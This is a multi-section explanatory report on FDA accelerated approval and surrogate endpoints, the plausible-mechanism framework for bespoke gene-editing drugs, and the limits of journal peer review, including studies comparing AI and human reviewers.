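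Few patients took aducanumab, partly because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen began the required confirmatory trial, ENVISION, but announced in January 2024 that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug so that it could put its resources elsewhere. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The FDA therefore never had to rule on whether its prediction was right, and nobody knows whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease.

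### What lecanemab added

Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai developed lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid. Its large trial, Clarity AD, used the same 18-point scale. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and patients on placebo by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) is about 27% of the decline on placebo. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, when these results were already public, and regular approval that July.

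Clarity AD makes the amyloid theory more credible than it was in 2021 and shows that it was wrong to rule out any benefit from removing plaque. It also makes EMERGE's result more credible, because the two trials found benefits of similar size. But lecanemab is a separate antibody that binds amyloid differently, and its success cannot explain why aducanumab removed plaque in ENGAGE without helping patients. A surrogate may predict benefit for one drug in a class and not for another, or only when the drug removes enough plaque early enough. The FDA would have needed to know which of these was true to be confident about aducanumab.

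A surrogate also gives little indication of how large a benefit will be. The difference in both successful trials was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice it. The size matters because the drugs carry risks, and an overseer who knows only that plaque has fallen cannot judge whether the benefit outweighs them. The most common side effect of aducanumab was swelling in the brain, which clinics had to monitor with repeated scans.

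### How provisional approvals have turned out

By June 2025 the FDA had granted 333 accelerated approvals based on surrogate endpoints, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covered approvals granted by the end of 2021 and found that the agency had converted half to regular approval. Companies or the agency had withdrawn 12%, and the rest were still pending.

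The FDA can convert an approval even if no one has shown that the drug benefits patients. The best evidence on this comes from cancer, where most accelerated approvals are. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. (Kesselheim is the adviser who resigned over aducanumab.) Each approval covers one use of one drug, so a drug can have several. The FDA had converted 29 (63%), ten had been withdrawn, and seven still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

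Only 20 of the 46 drugs, or 43%, had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. At least nine conversions therefore went to drugs that had shown neither. The authors also looked at all 48 conversions among cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2023:

| Main evidence for conversion | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 19 |
| Patients went longer before the cancer grew or they died | 21 |
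| Tumors shrank, with or without data on how long this lasted | 7 |
| None: the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

More than half of these drugs thus entered the market on one surrogate and gained regular approval on the same or another surrogate. Many cancer specialists would defend at least some of these decisions. Holding back a tumor can be worth something in itself, and a survival gain is hard to detect when patients in the control group go on to other effective treatments. Cliff accepts this for slow-growing cancers but wants good data on quality of life instead of survival data, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's report *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The study shows that the makers of the other drugs have not demonstrated that the drugs help, which does not mean the drugs are useless.

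The confirmatory trial also often tests something other than the original claim. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the FDA granted regular approval for a different use, frequently an earlier stage of treatment. This can bring a good drug to more people, but it can also leave open whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024 and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. A drug whose trial runs long is therefore less promising, on average, than it was at approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline. It also counted 31 withdrawals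 by August 2025. Of those, 23 had rested on trials with no control group, and these had lasted an average of five years before withdrawal.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

Before 2022, a company had little reason to finish its confirmatory trial quickly, because it could sell the drug in the meantime and a bad result could hurt it. Recruiting patients was also harder after approval, since they could get the drug from their doctor without risking a placebo.

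In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or start within a set time afterward. The agency must now specify the conditions of any required trial by the day of approval, and these can include enrollment targets and a completion date. It can also withdraw an approval through a faster procedure if:

- the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence
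- the trial fails to verify the benefit
- other evidence shows that the drug has not been shown to be safe or effective
- the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

The company still gets notice, an explanation and a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and it can appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the withdrawal.

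The FDA first used the faster procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals dates the drug's approval to February 26, 2021, and its withdrawal to February 23, 2024. That is about three years, compared with a median of more than ten for approvals granted between 1992 and 2001 that the agency or company later withdrew.

In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on the other new power, saying that it "generally intends" to require confirmatory trials to be under way before accelerated approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). A trial counts as under way if it has a target completion date, has made enough progress to suggest it will meet that date, and has begun enrolling patients, according to Targeted Oncology. The guidance, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and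 Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), was still a nonbinding draft in May 2026. Before it was issued, Richard Pazdur, the director of the agency's cancer center, had said that he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way even if the drug looked safe and effective, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

The law firm Gibson Dunn warns that companies will have to spend heavily on a large trial before they have anything to sell. This is a burden for small companies, but it also makes weak claims more expensive to make. By the reasoning of Bates and colleagues, that should discourage companies that privately doubt their drug.

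Two events in September 2026 suggest how the system now works. Taylor (2026) reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback* that Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA told them their data did not meet the requirements for accelerated approval. Two days after that report, the FDA withdrew its 2020 approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy.

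The FDA had approved Zepzelca because it shrank tumors. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the 724-person confirmatory trial, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. Zepzelca caused serious side effects in fewer patients, 35% compared with 64%. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result in June and said in August that it would ask the FDA to withdraw approval for this use. Getting the result had taken six years, but withdrawal took less than four months once the result was known.

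Jazz gave up the approval without the agency having to force it, which is typical. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counted 20 voluntary withdrawals after December 2020, most of them following pressure from the FDA's cancer office. The agency's formal powers to force a withdrawal probably matter most as a threat.

### Is early access worth the cost of undoing it?

The case for early access begins with patients who would not benefit from a late approval because they "do not have time" to wait, as some participants put it at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023).

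In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare received cancer drugs early under 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that early access gave these patients a total of 76,164 extra years of life, an average of about five months each, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that had been shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn.

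Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These are model estimates, and they may overstate the program's benefit because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a proven survival benefit. Even so, the melanoma result makes it hard to conclude that patients should have waited, though nobody could be sure in advance which three approvals would matter.

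Critics reply that provisional approvals are hardly provisional in practice. Cliff says the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an accelerated approval to a full one, because it becomes harder both to get further trials finished and to withdraw the drug. Before conversion, the trial is usually the slow step. In four cancer approvals that companies eventually gave up, between 12 and 113 months passed before the first bad result became public, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025).

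The same problem arises when the FDA requires follow-up studies for ordinary approvals. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts and required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled 21 by the fall of 2025. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to examine, and the agency has meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked to the drug.

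Tavneos may not be typical. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported in July 2026 on research that found companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs with such obligations. That figure covers all types of approval, and some of the completed studies may have been late.

Doctors also do not always seem to wait for the FDA to withdraw an approval before they prescribe a drug less. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on cancer drugs that lost approval for one use but stayed on sale for another. Doctors could legally have kept prescribing them for the lost use, but prescriptions fell after the negative trial result. This weakens the claim that approvals are hard to undo, at least where doctors have other treatments to offer. It also makes the trial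 result more important than the formal withdrawal.

Making the accelerated route stricter could push companies toward regular approval, which can also be based on surrogate endpoints. Over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A company that gets regular approval this way is not bound by the accelerated route's requirement to confirm the drug's benefit.

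On balance, the record supports early approval when a good trial is already enrolling and the agency is prepared to act on the result. The powers the agency gained in 2022 make both conditions more likely. They might not have been enough for aducanumab, because Biogen started its confirmatory trial and then stopped it when it gave up the drug.

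## Drug approval from a known mechanism when no large trial is possible

Biogen could have finished its confirmatory trial of aducanumab because millions of people have Alzheimer's disease, but nobody can run such a trial for a mutation with only one known patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for his mutation. The FDA has since proposed approving drugs of this kind based partly on how they work.

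### A drug for one child

KJ was born with severe CPS1 deficiency. Digesting protein produces ammonia, which the liver normally turns into urea with the help of the enzyme CPS1. KJ's liver could not make a working version of the enzyme, so ammonia could build up and damage his brain. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru et al., 2025), which describes his treatment, estimates that half of children with the severe form die in early infancy. A liver transplant would supply the enzyme, but KJ first had to grow large enough for one. He spent his first several months in the hospital on a very restrictive diet, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP).

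KJ inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. In one copy, a single wrong letter of DNA cut the enzyme short. His doctors used a base editor, a molecule that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting through both strands. They packed the genetic instructions for making the editor, along with a guide molecule to direct it to KJ's mutation, into tiny fat particles that the liver takes up readily.

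No human had received this drug before, and the main evidence that it would work came from mice. It had edited 42% of their liver cells, according to *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines* (Eglovitch, 2025). The team had also tested the drug's safety in monkeys and checked human cells for edits in the wrong places. The FDA reviewed the application within a week.

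The agency allowed the doctors to treat one patient, which is much less than allowing a company to sell a drug. It did so through expanded access, a procedure that usually gives very sick people drugs already in clinical trials. A low threshold is easy to defend here because refusing could well have meant brain damage or death for KJ, and a mistake would have harmed no other patient.

KJ received his first dose in February 2025 and two more after that. Musunuru and colleagues reported that within seven weeks of the first dose he could eat more protein and needed half as much of a drug that removes nitrogen from the body. He also recovered from viral infections, which can cause dangerous rises in ammonia, and had no serious side effects.

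These results are encouraging but limited. The doctors knew KJ had received the treatment when they changed his diet and medication. They did not take a liver biopsy, because of the risk to an infant, so nobody knows what share of his liver cells the drug edited. Seven weeks is also too short to tell whether the benefit will last.

### The framework

In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025), Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary used KJ's case to explain how the FDA might approve such treatments for sale. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for biological products. They proposed that the FDA would move toward authorizing a company's product after the company had successfully treated several consecutive patients with different bespoke therapies. The patients have to be consecutive because a company that could choose which ones to report would leave out its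 failures.

The FDA issued draft guidance on February 23, 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) concentrates on gene editing and on antisense drugs, which are short strands of genetic material that alter how much of a protein a cell makes. It has five elements:

- **A specific known cause.** The company should show that the patient's mutation causes the disease before treating anyone. Prasad and Makary ruled out diseases that doctors define by a collection of symptoms or by many unclear genetic associations.
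- **A treatment aimed at that cause.** The drug should act on the abnormality itself or close to it.
- **A natural-history comparison.** Natural history is the course a disease takes without treatment. If doctors know it well enough, records of untreated patients can take the place of a control group.
- **Evidence that the drug reached or edited its target.** This can come from a biopsy, but also from animals or cells.
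- **Clinical improvement.** The patient should do better in a way that the natural history does not explain.

The law still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA expects companies to provide it through one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, which can be data on the mechanism. The study may be the first in which any human takes the drug. The company should explain why a randomized trial is not feasible, choose its measurements in advance, and observe patients before treating them so that it can compare each patient's condition before and after treatment.

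The framework relies most on mechanism when a company wants to extend an approved product to new mutations. Many diseases can result from any of a large number of mutations in one gene, and a gene editor can often be redirected by changing only its guide molecule. The FDA proposes to accept a new version without testing it in patients if laboratory tests show that it edits the right place and an assessment of edits elsewhere supports its safety.

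### Why a mechanism can replace numbers of patients

A drug like KJ's works through a short chain of five steps: the particle reaches the liver, the editor corrects the letter, the cells make the enzyme, ammonia falls, and the child does better. If each step has a 95% chance of success given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 77% chance (0.95⁵). At 80% per step, it is 33%. A mechanism is therefore strong evidence only when the chain is short and researchers have measured most of it.

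For CPS1 deficiency, the evidence is good even on the later steps. People with one working copy of the gene, such as KJ's parents, are generally healthy, so correcting one copy should be enough. Liver transplants show that restoring the enzyme in the liver brings ammonia under control. Alzheimer's researchers had no comparable evidence about removing plaque when the FDA approved aducanumab. The board in *Salk*, the European patent case, likewise wanted evidence that a treatment acts on the disease's own mechanism.

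How much evidence a few treated patients can add depends on how the disease progresses without treatment. Suppose an effective drug improves 80% of patients, and four consecutive patients improve. If only 5% of patients improve without treatment, the likelihood ratio in favor of the drug is (0.80/0.05)⁴, or about 65,000. If half improve without treatment, the ratio is (0.80/0.50)⁴, or about 6.6, which would raise the probability that the drug works from 20% to only 62%.

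Both figures depend on the untreated patients being a fair comparison. They may not be, because children in an experimental program often get closer care than the children in old medical records. The FDA therefore asks companies to show that neither other treatments nor normal variation could reasonably explain the improvement. It is most willing to accept a simple before-and-after comparison when the improvement is dramatic, fast, and unlikely to happen on its own. For a disease that worsens slowly, it wants robust data on untreated patients.

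Testing a drug on a few patients provides much less evidence about its safety than about its efficacy. If a drug seriously harms 45% of the people who take it, there is a 5% chance that five patients will all escape that harm. The mechanism explains the drug's intended effect, but harm often comes from its other effects.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Heart attack survivors whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, so in the 1980s it seemed that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well. The FDA had approved both for rhythm disorders, and doctors were prescribing them widely.

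The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths after a heart attack. Its researchers first gave the drugs to heart attack survivors, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to stay on the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

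The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which probably set off new and deadlier rhythms in damaged muscle. The extra beats may also have been mainly a sign of heart damage rather than the cause of the deaths.

Without a control group, the harm would have been very hard to see. More than nine in ten patients on the drugs survived, and a doctor who lost one would naturally have blamed the heart attack. At the death rate in the trial, a doctor who treated five patients would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no deaths.

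| Element of the framework | KJ's treatment | The CAST drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Specific known cause | A mutation that disables one enzyme | Extra beats, which predicted death but might not cause it |
| Treatment aimed at the cause | Corrects the mutation | Suppressed the extra beats |
| Natural-history comparison | Severe disease, often fatal in infancy | Most patients survived either way |
| Evidence of reaching the target | Edited liver cells in mice | Suppressed beats in every patient enrolled |
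| Clinical improvement | More protein, less medication | More deaths |

The CAST drugs had better evidence of reaching their target than KJ's drug did, since the researchers had seen the effect in each patient. But the drugs would have failed the first element, because nobody had shown that the extra beats caused the deaths. This is a reason to apply the first element strictly, though doing so gives less protection against a drug that corrects a true cause but does harm in another way. For example, a gene editor could change DNA in the wrong place, or the particles that carry it could provoke an immune reaction. Researchers can test for both in the laboratory, but they can miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

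The draft guidance is also looser than the original proposal. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, summarized Prasad and Makary's proposal as requiring drugs to act on the abnormality itself and not on "downstream components." The draft also allows drugs that act on a well-characterized downstream or compensatory mechanism, if the rationale is clear. Each step further from the cause adds another causal claim that could be wrong.

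### Follow-up after approval

The FDA expects to know little about safety when it approves one of these products, so it will probably require or request further studies afterward. For gene editing, those studies may include long-term monitoring for delayed side effects. Prasad and Makary wanted companies to check whether the benefit lasts, look for unintended edits and study how early treatment affects children's growth and development. Accelerated approvals of these products are subject to the same rules on confirmatory trials and withdrawal as those of other drugs.

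Withdrawing a treatment protects patients less when its effects are permanent. A patient can stop taking an antisense drug, but a doctor cannot reverse a gene editor's change to a child's DNA, so withdrawing the editor would protect only future patients. That is an argument for demanding more evidence before approving a gene editor, although the agency's draft does not set a separate standard of effectiveness for permanent treatments.

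The February guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and no approval based on it appears to have been announced. On October 27 the FDA issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on how companies should apply for approval and manage products afterward, and took comments until November 27. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, it covers products that a company develops in several versions under a single application for human testing. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, says the aim is to create a way to approve therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

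### The dispute over evidence standards

Few critics object to using the framework for a child like KJ. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called it appropriate for individual patients whose diseases have well-understood causes (Gardner and Lim, 2025, *What the shutdown's end means for FDA*). Critics mainly worry that the FDA will apply it to other diseases.

Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) contains comments to the FDA from Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who study law, medicine and ethics at the University of Pennsylvania. They support the goal and think the framework suits treatments for one or a few patients, but they found the draft's limits in tension with FDA leaders' public statements. Prasad and Makary had written that the approach would also be available for common diseases with unmet need. Tracy Beth Høeg, who directed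 the agency's drug center, had said it would not be limited to ultra-rare diseases. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe asked for changes to keep the framework from inappropriately lowering the agency's standards. They also objected that the FDA had first announced the policy in a journal article, which they said violated the agency's rules for issuing guidance.

In November 2025, Ropes & Gray asked how such approvals would satisfy the requirement of substantial evidence, which the article had not addressed. The FDA answered in its February draft. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency dropped the word "pathway" and made clear that it was not creating a new route to approval or a new standard of review. Companies would still have to meet the existing requirement, and the framework describes how they could do so.

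That answer is correct about the law, but it does not settle the critics' concern, because much weaker evidence can satisfy the same test. "Adequate and well-controlled" once usually meant two trials with a randomized control group. Here it can mean that researchers compared a handful of patients against medical records.

For very rare diseases, accepting thinner evidence is defensible because the alternative is usually no approved treatment. That reason doesn't apply to a common disease, where a company could recruit enough patients for a randomized trial. The draft already asks companies to explain why such a trial is not feasible. If the FDA enforces that request, the framework will exclude most common diseases, despite what FDA officials have said about extending it to them.

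## Journal peer review and what publication certifies

Scientific journals rely on peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, called referees or reviewers, and uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. Usually nobody outside the research team has looked at the data before the paper is published. The FDA, by contrast, can inspect the raw data behind a company's trials before it approves a drug.

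### What reviewers check

A reviewer reads the manuscript and considers whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the work is new. She can ask the authors for an explanation, another analysis or a further experiment, but she rarely repeats any of the work. Richard Smith, who had edited the medical journal BMJ for 13 years, wrote in *Peer review* (2006) that it is "vanishingly rare" for someone reviewing a paper to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references. The BMJ reserved the right to ask authors for their raw data, but its editors did so only once or twice, and found checking it difficult, expensive and slow.

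Reviewers also have little time. In one BMJ trial described in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, they spent just under two hours on each manuscript. According to the commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, reviewers seldom have the data or analysis code, and could not realistically check them if they did.

Reviewers judge the authors' account of the work. If a paper reports that 120 of 200 patients improved on a drug, a reviewer can ask how the authors chose the patients, but she normally has to trust that the patients existed. This is why Smith thinks peer review catches fraud only by chance. Reviewers can check a mathematical proof directly because the whole argument is on the page, although they can still be unable to verify a long one.

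### Papers with planted errors

In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later recalled in Times Higher Education that no reviewer in an eight-error test had found more than five, and that a fifth had found none.

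*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reported on each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it helped only slightly. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

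These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in the eight-error test. She wrote that she had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more, and never heard back.

Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection spotted fewer errors than those who did. One error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

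Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, all three will miss it with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Suppose the editor rejects the paper whenever someone notices the error, and that papers without it always pass. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is free of the error by about three (1/0.34). That is useful evidence, but much weaker than many readers probably assume. The factor of three is also optimistic, because some errors are harder to see than others and all three reviewers are likely to miss the hard ones.

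### When two committees judge the same paper

In computer science, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers much as journals do. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

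| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 51% |

The committees accepted only about a quarter of the papers, so they could agree on most rejections and still disagree on half of the acceptances. In 2021 a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common.

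Committees can disagree about whether to accept a paper without disagreeing about whether it is true, because they also judge whether it is novel and important. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. More worryingly, in 2021 the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each appeared to have a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

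Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among rejected papers later published elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to receive fewer citations. This pattern suggests that reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations measure influence rather than truth.

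More agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong.

### Microsoft's paper and Microsoft's announcement

Publication can lend weight to a claim the journal never accepted. In February 2025, Microsoft announced the world's first chip powered by topological qubits and published an accompanying Nature paper by more than 160 of its researchers.

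A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and ordinary qubits lose their information easily. Microsoft wants to protect the information with Majorana zero modes, which are collective states of electrons that theorists expect to find at the two ends of certain superconducting wires. The information would be spread across both ends, so a disturbance at one end should not destroy it.

The paper claimed much less than the announcement. It reported measuring a wire's parity, which is whether the wire held an even or odd number of electrons. A topological qubit would need such a measurement, but the researchers acknowledged that an ordinary superconductor could produce the same effect, as physicist Henry Legg's *Comment on “Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices”* (2025) notes.

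Nature published the reviewers' reports with the paper, in a file that opens with a note from the editors. In the note, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *FAQ on Microsoft’s topological qubit thing*, the editors wrote that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" in the devices. They said they were publishing the work because it introduced a design that might allow future experiments on such modes. Physics World reports that the editors had gone back to two of the reviewers to establish that the paper was technically correct.

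Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, told Fortune (2025) that there was a "massive disconnect" between Microsoft's article in Nature and the company's public claims. The editors had been careful, but few people who heard the announcement would have opened the review file. Anyone who knew only that Microsoft had announced topological qubits and that Nature had published its paper could easily have concluded that the journal had accepted that claim.

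Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said there might never be one moment when everyone was convinced. He argued that explanations without topology would need more and more fine-tuning as the company took more kinds of measurement (Castelvecchi, *Microsoft Claims Quantum-Computing Breakthrough*, 2025). This reasonably describes how a scientific case builds up, but it relies on measurements still to come, and the company had already announced the qubit as an accomplished fact. When Nayak presented the work to physicists the following month, many in the audience doubted the claim, according to the American Physical Society.

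Legg challenged the narrower claim too. A wire's parity is protected only if the wire has an energy gap, a range of energies its electrons cannot have. Without one, stray particles can change the parity. Microsoft had used a software procedure to find settings where it believed there was a gap. In March 2025 Legg criticized that procedure, using the company's public data and the review file.

On June 24, 2026, Nature published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg, together with a reply from Microsoft. Earlier that month, Microsoft had announced a second chip, Majorana 2. *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new chip could hold quantum information for an average of 20 seconds, compared with milliseconds for conventional chips. *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026)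 describes the announcement as another bold claim with scant evidence.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *《自然》刊文再质疑微软量子计算重大突破，双方各执一词* (2026) relays Reuters interviews about the critique. Legg said the software's results were inconsistent and misreported, and that a full dataset Microsoft had released outside the paper showed only random noise. Microsoft replied in Nature that the software was useful for finding the best places on a chip to put qubits. Nayak compared the dispute to arguing about whether flight is possible while standing next to an airplane.

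A chip that computed reliably would be strong evidence that Microsoft's approach works, much as one energy measurement settled the argument over Joseph Newman's machine. But software can help engineers tune a chip whether or not it contains Majorana zero modes, so the software's usefulness does not refute Legg's criticism.

Nature did not retract the paper when it published the critique, according to Stephen Nellis of Reuters. It had previously retracted two other papers that Microsoft had backed. The company says the earlier research took place outside its laboratories and that it did not review the data before publication. For the 2025 paper, Legg could work from public data soon after publication, but 16 months passed before Nature published his critique.

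### How AI reviewers compare

AI systems can do some of the checking that human reviewers have no time for. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. They gave three AI models the original manuscripts, with any supplementary files and code, and asked each model for up to five criticisms of each paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' own human reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

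| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column was statistically significant. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI models here by making them leave out minor points, while human reviewers made about nine points each, including minor ones. The best human reviewers still produced about twice as many fully successful criticisms in total as GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, so the AI scores are probably out of date.

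The scientists also commented on what the AI models did well and badly. The models read the authors' code, which human reviewers seldom do, and sometimes found that it did not match the method in the paper. Their most common mistake was not knowing a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such information internal and that nobody expects authors to publish it. Another common mistake was criticizing a paper for lacking something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction.

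*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that used AI to review live submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. It gave no scores and did not recommend acceptance or rejection.

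Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 54% of those who answered questions about the AI reviews found them useful, and 20% did not. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. People chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent everyone who took part.

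Tests with planted errors allow a rough comparison with the BMJ's reviewers. Biswas and colleagues introduced 783 flaws into published papers, one at a time, and ran their system on each altered version. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and used them to test general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools.

| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
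|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 people | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 people per paper | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 29% to 33% |
| Biswas and colleagues | The AAAI-26 system | 783, one at a time | 64% |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems and settings | 100 across ten papers | 30% to 71% |

The papers and errors differed from test to test, and the human reviewers could stop once they had found enough to reject a paper. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that good AI systems now search for errors more thoroughly than a typical human reviewer. They are weaker on judgment. The AAAI-26 system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance.

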